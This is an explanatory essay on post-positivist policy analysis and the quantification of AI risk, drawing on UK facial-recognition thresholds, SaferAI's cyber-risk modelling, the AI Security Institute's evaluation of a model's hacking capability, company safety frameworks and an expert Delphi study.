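# Post-positivist policy analysis and the assessment of AI risk when values are contested

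## What post-positivist policy analysis is and what it rejects

Post-positivist policy analysis is an approach to studying public policy that political scientists and planners developed between the 1970s and the 1990s. They hold that nobody can fully separate facts from values in a policy dispute. They treat evidence as part of an argument that also rests on assumptions and value judgments, and they consider it part of the analyst's job to examine those openly. They developed the approach in opposition to positivist policy analysis, in which the analyst takes the goals as given, keeps facts apart from values, and uses empirical and quantitative methods to find the best means. Formal assessment of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly follows the positivist pattern. "Risk" here means the likelihood and severity of a harm.

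The two approaches differ most visibly in disputes where everyone accepts the measurements, such as the one over police use of facial recognition in the United Kingdom. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, and software searches the Police National Database for faces similar enough to pass a confidence threshold. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, to test the software. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the test was meant to help police understand and reduce bias and to inform investment decisions.

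Police chiefs learned the results in September 2024. The software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the photograph showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* by Liberty Investigates, the campaign group Liberty's journalism unit. Under the lower threshold, 56% of searches returned a potential match, compared with 14% under the higher one, according to council documents quoted in *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access* on the technology news site Techdirt.

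The laboratory's findings did not change between the council's decision to raise the threshold and its decision to lower it. More data would have helped somewhat, because the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost matches were correct. Techdirt's writer assumes the remaining matches were better, while the forces evidently wanted the others back. Even if the council had known exactly how many were correct, it would still have had to decide how many useful leads justify one more wrong match, and whether it matters that wrong matches fall more often on some groups than on others. The data protection regulator objected on different grounds. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with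 the Home Office and the police. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog for the technology.

### The positivist model

In *Beyond Empiricism* (1998), the political scientist Frank Fischer describes the positivist model in order to attack it. He lists its tools, from regression and survey research to systems analysis. Three of them are enough to show how an analyst would handle the police threshold.

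In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst puts a value, usually in money, on each consequence of each option and recommends the option with the largest surplus. If a given threshold yields *L* useful leads and *W* wrong matches a year, each lead is worth *v* and each wrong match costs *c*, the analyst picks the threshold that maximises *vL* − *cW*. Operations research uses a mathematical model of an organisation's activity to find the arrangement that does best on a stated objective within stated limits, such as the threshold that yields the most leads from a fixed number of officer hours. In hypothesis testing, the most basic of the three, the researcher states a claim that data could contradict, such as "the software errs equally often on Black and white faces", and rejects it if the observed results would be very improbable if the claim were true.

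A laboratory can help to estimate *L* and *W* but cannot supply *v* and *c*, and on the positivist view it should not try. Fischer calls the underlying principle the fact-value dichotomy. It requires researchers to confine themselves to empirical questions and stay neutral about ends, which they leave to politics. He concedes that adherence varies in practice, but says research must at least officially respect the principle to count as valid. There is a respectable case for the principle, since it discourages analysts from finding what they hope to find and keeps unelected experts from presenting their own politics as science.

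Fischer complains that the rule has worked differently in practice. Because analysts may not discuss ends, they have tended to translate political questions into technical ones and then look for answers in better management and programme design. He calls the result technocratic, meaning that technical experts settle a public question by technical criteria. He also sees a distaste for democracy in the field's vocabulary, where "pressures" and "expedient adjustments" stand for ordinary political bargaining. The police threshold was technocratic in this sense, because it was a software setting that a professional body changed twice in about a month without the regulator's knowledge.

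### Fischer's critique

Fischer starts by arguing that scientists rely on theoretical assumptions and practical judgments at every stage of their work, from choosing what to observe to explaining the results. They therefore always measure an interpretation of the object rather than the object itself. He adds that scientists almost never report these judgments in their published papers.

In April 2026, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, the US company Anthropic, regarded as unusually good at hacking. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber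 capabilities*, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and performance was still rising at that limit. The result could well have been different with a higher limit or a defended network. On this evidence, Fischer is right that judgments shape the number. He is wrong, at least here, that scientists hide them, because the institute published its choices and warned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

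Fischer argues that theories remain "underdetermined", meaning that the available data fit more than one of them. A prediction follows from a hypothesis plus many background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not reveal which of them is wrong. For example, Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, which involved the control systems of an industrial site. The AI Security Institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-type part of the network. The institute reported that a newer version later completed both simulations. Fischer concludes that conclusive disproof is largely impossible, and he cites historical studies in which scientists kept defending theories long after the evidence went against them. The institute's handling of the failure suggests a milder conclusion, because the testers could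 tell, by checking where the attempts stopped, which explanation the failure did not support.

Since every finding rests on judgments of this kind, anyone who dislikes a finding can pick one and dispute it. Fischer saw this in environmental policy, where each side hired its own experts and read the same results its own way. AI developers differ over policy in a similar way, though less bitterly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network attack in 2 of 10 runs, close to the 3 of 10 for the first version of Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). Anthropic had given its model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI had announced that it would open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). The difference was one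 of degree, since OpenAI also restricted some access, keeping a less guarded version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). No one can work out from such similar scores how much early help for defenders is worth if some attackers get help too.

Fischer argues that the crucial debates in politics are seldom about data and mostly about the assumptions that organise the data, including how the problem is defined. An analyst who tries to set values aside still relies on them, because the analyst adopts whatever definition of the problem is already in force. The analysis may then support the existing distribution of power, whether or not the analyst intends this. For example, the lower setting of the police threshold looks sensible when officials describe it as a question of investigative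 productivity, but looks like a defect that the police chose to keep when it is described as a question of equal treatment.

Fischer's appeal to physics is the weakest of these arguments. He takes quantum mechanics and chaos theory to have undermined the picture of a stable, predictable world, but physicists predict the statistics of quantum experiments with great precision, chaotic systems can follow deterministic laws, and neither theory bears on whether an analyst's values influence a survey. He also claims more than he needs to when he says that a fact is in effect the decision of a particular community of inquirers. Laurence Lynn, a scholar of public management, later replied that such critics caricature what analysts do. The argument about goals does not depend on either claim, because the police chiefs would have faced the same choice even if the laboratory's figures had been certain.

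Fischer still sees a place for measurement. He accepts that there are real objects independent of the people who study them, and that an interpretation with no plausible relation to those objects must be rejected. He also allows that technical judgment matters more in some cases than in others, and he wants researchers to establish the mix case by case. But he rejects the idea that data alone can justify a policy conclusion. On his account, a conclusion is an argument that connects the data with normative assumptions, the judgments made in collecting the data and the circumstances of the case. Elsewhere he sorts such arguments into levels, from the efficiency of a programme up to the way of life it supports. The reasoning, which he calls by Aristotle's term *phronesis*, or practical reason, resembles that of a doctor or a judge who has to decide a particular case with incomplete knowledge.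 The expert's role therefore changes from supplying answers that end the discussion to helping citizens work out their own.

### How the tradition formed

The doubts were older than Fischer's essay. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published in 1973 by the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber, distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. A chess problem or an equation is tame because the solver knows what would count as a solution and when to stop. Poverty and crime are wicked. Any statement of the problem already contains an idea of the remedy, so people who disagree about the remedy will also disagree about how to state the problem. The work is never finished, and solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. Rittel and Webber added that every attempt to solve a wicked problem has consequences that planners cannot undo. The police threshold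 fits this description only in part. No test could have shown that either setting was the true one, but the council could reverse its order within a month.

Giandomenico Majone, a public policy scholar, applied the point to the analyst's daily work in *Evidence, Argument, and Persuasion in the Policy Process* (1989). He wrote that analysts produce arguments, which typically mix factual statements with interpretation, opinion and evaluation. He compared the analyst more to a lawyer than to an engineer. Fischer thought this was correct but incomplete, because Majone had not explained how normative assumptions get the analyst from findings to conclusions. Fischer and the planning scholar John Forester gave the movement its name with an edited volume, *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis and Planning* (1993). The movement drew on Jürgen Habermas's critique of technocracy, Michel Foucault's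 work on discourse and power, and American pragmatism. Fischer often noted that it also had a precedent within policy analysis, where Harold Lasswell, a founder of the discipline, had called for a "policy science of democracy" in 1951.

Three methods came out of this work. Argumentative analysis breaks a policy claim into evidence, assumptions and value premises, then tests the links between them. In frame analysis, analysts look for the underlying story each party uses to define the problem, and ask the parties to examine their stories together. Public deliberation brings citizens, often chosen by lot, together with experts to weigh evidence and recommend a course of action.

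Relations with the positivist mainstream remain unsettled. Fischer (2025), in *Interpretivism vs. positivism in policy studies*, responds to recent calls for the two sides to collaborate by exploring the difficulties. Interpretivists, the broader group to which he belongs, study what policies mean to the people involved. In 1998 he was already wary of similar offers from leading empiricists, who had begun to accept qualitative research on condition that its results were empirically testable. Fischer saw this as another repair to the positivist model, because the condition assumed that model's idea of knowledge.

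The word "postpositivism" causes some confusion because it has a second meaning in the philosophy of science. There it covers a set of amendments to positivism, many of which go back to Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can never verify a general theory but can expose it to tests that might falsify it. Philosophers in this line accept that a researcher's values and background beliefs influence observation, but they treat that influence as a bias to detect and correct, and they keep objective truth as the goal. Fischer places Popper among his opponents because he sees falsification as the core of the positivist creed. But in a note to the 1998 essay, he follows the education scholar Egon Guba in defining postpositivism as the idea that reality exists but nobody can ever fully understand it, with objectivity as an ideal that depends on a critical community. Most of Popper's followers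 could accept that definition. They disagree with Fischer about what to do with values, which they want to filter out of the findings and he wants people to debate.

### Risk analysis as a way of regulating AI

Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, applies the critique to AI in *Can critical policy studies outsmart AI?* (Paul 2022). She objects to governments' enthusiasm for AI as a cure for slow and biased administration and to the regulation of AI "as a matter of rational risk analysis", calling both "conceptually flawed and democratically problematic". She wants researchers to uncover the norms and values behind AI in public policy, study how officials and machines actually work together, and ask whom the technology and its regulation benefit. The aim, according to the University of Bergen's *Can critical policy studies outsmart AI*, is to make public-sector AI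 a political subject again and to have a societal dialogue about where it helps and where it does not.

The main target is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four classes of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and imposes stricter rules on the higher ones. Paul followed her agenda with a study of how the European Commission arrived at this scheme, using documents and interviews with experts. In *European Artificial Intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2023), Paul finds that risk analysis gave the Commission a way to put an uncertain field in order and to build a common European market with trustworthiness as its trademark. The Commission banned some uses outright as matters of deep value conflict and promised tight control of the high-risk ones. The bans complicate her charge a little, since they show that officials did not claim to calculate everything.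 They also support it, because deciding which uses to ban and which to regulate as risks was not a matter of measurement. Pham and Davies reach a related view in *What problems is the AI Act solving?* (2024), where they argue that European policy treats AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and that the risk categories allow the two pictures to coexist.

Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions without the post-positivist vocabulary. Margot Kaminski argues in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that choosing risk regulation is itself a significant value choice, because it presumes that developers will build and use AI systems and that regulators will then correct them. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, observe that earlier European risk regulation dealt with measurable physical harm, while the proposed Act dealt with threats to human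 rights, which are hard to quantify. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the difficulty to the ambiguity of rights and social values, which regulators must select, interpret and specify before they can assess risks to them.

Ebers (2024) takes the opposite view in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that risk-based regulation is the right approach because it keeps rules proportionate and avoids over-regulation, and he criticizes the Act for not following it consistently enough. Greater consistency would help where the parties agree on the harm and lack only a good estimate of it, but it would not have helped the police chiefs decide what an investigative lead is worth. Paul's critique is much stronger against the claim that risk categories follow from measurement than against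 measurement itself, since a laboratory test was needed to establish which groups the police software was more likely to mismatch.

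## How AI risk is put into numbers

The laboratory that tested the police software had photographs of known people, so it could count the wrong matches. People who assess advanced AI systems seldom have anything to count, because the harms that worry them most are rare or have not happened. Engineers had the same problem with nuclear reactors and aircraft. They broke an accident into steps, estimated the probability of each step, and combined the estimates into a probability for an accident that had not yet happened. Several groups are now trying to do this for AI, and their work makes the strongest case for settling questions of AI risk by expert calculation.

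One of the most detailed attempts to put AI risk into numbers comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 its researchers published two linked papers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The researchers object to AI companies' usual practice of testing what a model can do and adding safeguards once it can do too much. They argue that a dangerous ability is only a source of risk, and that testing for it leaves out who would use the model, against whom and with what success. Such tests also cannot show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, because nobody has measured the risk itself.

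### SaferAI's six steps

For misuse by attackers, Murray and colleagues calculate a risk estimate as a product of four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios. They list actors, targets and methods for a cyberattack, which gives 560 combinations. They keep a small number that are plausible, resemble recorded attacks, and seem likely to be made easier by AI.

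In the second step they break each scenario down into quantities that an expert can estimate. They break down the probability of success the most, because an attacker usually has to complete a chain of actions. If every action is necessary, the probability of success is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where each *p* is the chance of completing one action given that the earlier ones worked. If the attacker can try two independent routes to the same point, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but the researchers acknowledge that experts who estimate separate steps may each have a different attack in mind, and the combined figure may then describe no attack that could really take place.

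The third step is to estimate each factor for a world without AI, using incident reports, historical rates and expert review. The researchers use this baseline to estimate how much risk AI adds, which they call "uplift".

In step four, the researchers choose an indicator of what an AI model can do, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. For cyberattacks they chose Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

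No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful break-ins to company networks, so the fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgments from experts where data are scarce. The researchers show an expert a benchmark task and ask, for example, how likely it is that a criminal group could write the malicious software it needs with a model that can reliably solve that task but none harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty. The answers form a curve that links benchmark scores to risk, and assessors can later place a new model on that curve without consulting the experts again.

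The procedure is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing their colleagues' estimates. Each expert first estimates alone. The group then discusses the differences, each expert estimates again, and the researchers combine the second set of answers. For every quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

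The last step combines the estimates. The figures in the following example are invented.

| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5 | 2% | $1 million | $10 million |
| With AI | 150 | 8 | 3% | $1 million | $36 million |

Here AI increases the number of attackers by 50%, the number of attempts each one makes by 60%, and the success rate by 50%. Together, these increases multiply the expected damage by 3.6 (1.5 × 1.6 × 1.5). An assessor who looked only at the success rate would miss most of the increase.

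The example is also misleadingly exact. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and success rate could each be a third too high or too low, the total with AI could lie anywhere between about $11 million and $85 million, although the extremes require all three errors to go in the same direction. Murray and colleagues deal with this through Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many rounds, a computer draws one value for each factor from the range that an expert gave, multiplies the values and records the total. Each round uses a single expert's answers, so an expert's pessimistic estimates for several factors are combined with each other rather than with other experts' estimates. The recorded totals show how widely the expected damage might vary, and support claims such as "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $20 million".

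Murray and colleagues intend the method for the four kinds of risk that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems. They do not claim that it works for bias or labour market disruption. It suits harms with an identifiable actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable result. Unemployment that spreads through an economy over several years does not clearly have any of these.

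### The cyber study

Murray and colleagues modeled nine attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They published one baseline in full, for criminal groups of about ten people who break into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

The researchers' most likely estimate was ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. They put the chance of getting into the network at 60%, of running malicious code there at 50%, and of gaining administrator rights at 70%. Six further steps follow, ending with the encryption of the files. Multiplying the probabilities of all nine steps gives a success rate of about 6%. The victim then pays in about 30% of cases, so roughly 2% of attempts end in a paid ransom. On these figures, 2,000 attempts a year would lead to about 130 successful attacks and 40 ransoms. Murray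 and colleagues simulate the whole distribution because multiplying most likely values in this way is statistically unsound. Their ranges are also very wide, from one group to 40 and from 75 attempts per group to 500, so the number of attempts a year could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to join a two-round Delphi study. The ransomware scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, so the researchers used human experts only for that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of security specialist.

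The study compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. With the October 2025 AI, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. It was lower for espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI reduced the risk.

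The researchers could check the simulated experts against human ones only in the ransomware scenario. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated one. The human experts also disagreed widely about quantities, and more so as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline the researchers had supplied, apparently without taking it into account.

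Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help people rank risks and see which steps of an attack AI helps with most. That advice seems right, because the totals could be too high or too low. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not react, which overstates the risk. They also understate the risk from rare disasters, because the experts gave ranges for average damage, so an attack a thousand times worse than the average hardly enters the calculation.

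The AI in the study is also out of date. The best model of October 2025 solved a little over half of the Cybench tasks, and six months later Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the UK institute's simulated attack. The hypothetical AI that solves every benchmark task is probably now the better guide to the AI that attackers could have.

### How thresholds work

To decide whether to allow the model, a regulator needs a threshold to compare with the estimate of $36 million a year. Regulators and AI developers use three kinds of threshold, which measure different things.

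A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that will be accepted. The standard model comes from aviation, where 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues calculate that this is one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a comparable goal in 1986, that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Both limits attach a frequency to a kind of harm, so an engineer who has estimated the frequency can tell whether a design passes.

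A capability threshold is a stated ability of an AI model that triggers extra safeguards. The company promises that if tests show a model has the ability, it will not release the model without certain protections. Companies use thresholds as a stand-in for risk because testers can check an ability before release, but nobody can observe how often a model causes catastrophes before it is used. The weakness, which SaferAI has criticized, is that the same ability may be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another.

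A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI applies to models above 10²⁶. Developers can work out the figure before they start training, and it is hard to dispute. But it is a weak indicator of what the finished model can do, and it doesn't measure harm. Legislators use the threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

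The three could be used together, with compute determining which models to assess, capability tests determining which safeguards to apply, and a risk threshold determining whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Murray and colleagues describe how to connect capability tests to a risk threshold. A regulator would turn a general limit into one for each modelled scenario, calculate how much the safeguards must reduce the risk to stay below it, and measure whether they do. If the limit in the invented example were $20 million a year, the safeguards would have to prevent about 44% of the expected damage with AI. At present, companies and legislators rely mainly on compute and capability, and hardly anyone has set a risk threshold of the kind used in aviation.

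### Company frameworks and the legal definition of catastrophe

After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must now supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to publish one, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

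OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both sets of rules. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage or losses. California's SB 53 uses the same figures but counts serious injuries along with deaths.

OpenAI divides each kind of risk into tiers of capability. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule this out. It describes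 the final decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and it does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

OpenAI specifies how severe a harm must be before it counts, at fifty deaths or $1 billion, but gives no figure for how probable such a harm may be before the company withholds a model. The aviation rule specifies both severity and probability. A regulator therefore could not use an estimate from SaferAI's method to determine whether a model passes OpenAI's framework.

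OpenAI's vagueness on this point is common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several companies judged their risk relative to that of their competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

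These scores need some caution. They measure what the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues also work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow a standard that SaferAI helped to write. A company that doubts the value of quantified limits would score badly for that reason alone. One finding is less open to this objection. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies had committed to less than at least one competitor.

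Vagueness also has causes other than reluctance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that standards bodies wrote most of their rules on AI risk for systems with a single narrow purpose. Such a system has an intended use, so an assessor can list the ways it might fail. No such list exists for a general-purpose model, and the science changes too quickly for a stable consensus on how to test it.

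### The Delphi study of 272 experts

SaferAI's researchers model one scenario at a time and leave out harms that have no attacker or chain of events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers far more kinds of harm but asks much coarser questions. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of AI risk in three rounds. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. After each round, the experts saw how the others had answered and why, and could revise their own answers.

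On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. When the experts assumed instead that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, all the estimates fell, though none below 5%. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

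SaferAI's method does not cover two or three of those five risks. The clearest case is inequality and unemployment, because Murray and colleagues expressly make no claim about effects on the labour market. Anyone who considered only risks that have a detailed model would therefore miss some that the experts expect to persist.

The percentages are averages of personal belief, and Saeri and colleagues say that readers should not treat them as frequencies. They may be too high, for several reasons. Only 163 of the 826 people invited directly completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The experts rated only the risks they knew well, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. Forecasting research has also found that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate prediction do. In forecasting tournaments,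 estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The gap between these estimates and the survey's is smaller than it looks, because the tournaments counted only events that killed some 800 million people.

Comparisons between figures in this field depend heavily on how each source defines catastrophe. The Delphi study's threshold is 20,000 times higher than California's in deaths but only 100 times higher in dollars, a difference that reflects a judgment about how to weigh lives against money. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial run, when they learned that some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

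The experts agreed more readily on who is vulnerable and who is responsible. They rated the public and AI users as the most vulnerable, and placed most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could in principle settle the disagreements about vulnerability, but they regard those about responsibility as largely normative and do not expect more data to resolve them.

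### What numbers do well

Even a poor estimate can show people where they disagree. In the invented example, suppose one expert thinks AI raises the success rate to 3% and another thinks it stays at 2%. They agree on everything else, so the first expects $36 million of damage and the second $24 million. If they had called the risk "serious" and "moderate", neither would have known that the dispute was about the success rate, or what kind of experiment might resolve it.

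SaferAI's published baseline lets a critic change an estimate and see how the result changes. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten ransomware groups by starting with 700 criminal affiliates and narrowing them down by size, target and method of attack. One step assumed that 40% both encrypt files and steal data. They acknowledged that the sources conflicted, and three of the reports they cite found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. A critic who thought those reports more relevant could put in the higher figure, see that the number of groups roughly doubles, and then ask which other estimates to re-examine. Simulation can also show which uncertain factor contributes most to the spread of the total, and therefore where further research would be most useful.

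Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage, which should be reviewed if recorded damage hardly changes from one year to the next. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage would be consistent with almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues also ran a small test of their own procedure, altering three of the twelve probabilities that an expert reviewer was about to check, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that experts do not simply approve whatever figures they receive.

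For stronger tests, Murray and colleagues want to register predictions in advance and compare them with the results of experiments in which some people attempt a hacking task with AI and others without it. One of their ransomware models already predicts that groups will make many more attempts once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, and the researchers expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. Such a rise would be hard to interpret because AI systems and criminal tactics are both changing quickly and their effects are difficult to separate.

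The forecasts in the Delphi study will be even harder to check. They cover five years, ending in September 2030, and the experts could have been right even if none of the 18 catastrophes happens by then. If the 18 risks were independent and 10% each, there would be no catastrophe about 15% of the time, and more often if the risks tended to rise and fall together.

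## Where values enter the numbers

The invented estimate of $36 million a year for AI-assisted cyberattacks measured damage in dollars, so a $1 million ransom paid by a hospital counts the same as one paid by a casino, even if the hospital also has to cancel operations. An analyst could put a price on the cancelled operations, report them separately, or leave them out because the data are poor. Incident reports can show how many operations hospitals cancel after an attack, but not how many dollars a cancelled operation is worth.

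Philosophers speak of fact-value entanglement when a factual finding depends on value choices that someone made in producing or describing it. Critics of expert-run risk assessment build an argument on it:

1. A risk estimate requires choices that the evidence does not fix.
2. Those choices can change the verdict on whether a risk is acceptable.
3. Only values can justify the choices.
4. Technical skill alone therefore does not entitle experts to settle them.

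Even an honest analyst has to decide how to count the cancelled operations, so the argument does not imply that anyone is biased. It also does not imply that the estimates are wrong.

### Choices that the evidence leaves open

Some engineers who practise risk analysis accept that evidence does not settle every choice an analyst makes. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, start from the three questions that define risk in engineering: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. They hold that hazards are real whether or not anyone has noticed them, and that probability is indispensable. But they point out that an analyst can treat a chemical storage site as an explosion hazard, a threat to groundwater, a source of long-term exposure, or the possible start of a chain of failures in neighbouring plants. All four descriptions may be accurate, and the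 analyst has to choose among them before assigning any probabilities. The probabilities cannot show which description matters most.

A single risk figure also hides differences that people care about. An average of one death a year could mean one death every year, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a thousand deaths. Engineers often plot the likelihood of accidents against their size to show both.

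The philosopher Heather Douglas found choices of this kind much earlier in the research process. Her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses a study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists looked for tumours in slides of the rats' livers. Other pathologists later examined the same slides and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Calling every borderline slide a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous than calling them all healthy. People who grade an AI model's answers face similar borderline cases when deciding whether an answer gave a novice "meaningful help" with a weapon.

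Not every open choice is a value choice. When SaferAI's researchers estimated how many ransomware groups also steal data, they were choosing between conflicting sources, and better records of attacks could show which source was right. An analyst may also prefer a simple curve to a complicated one because simple curves have predicted better in the past. Philosophers call accuracy, simplicity and similar criteria epistemic values, and preferring them does not commit the analyst to any view of what is good for people. The claim that only values can justify the open choices is therefore too broad unless it includes epistemic values, and then it is no longer a reason against leaving the choices to experts. The claim is much more plausible for choices about how bad each kind of error would be, what words such as "fair" should mean, and how much harm is acceptable.

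### What a mistake would cost

Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the required strength depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

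A little algebra shows how the costs affect a decision. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require an expensive safeguard before a company releases an AI model. Let *p* be the probability that the model will contribute to a serious attack without the safeguard. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly, and *L* the loss from failing to act when the danger is real. On average, the two possible mistakes cost:

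acting: (1 − *p*) × *C*

waiting: *p* × *L*

Acting is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pL*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *L*), so the regulator should act if

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

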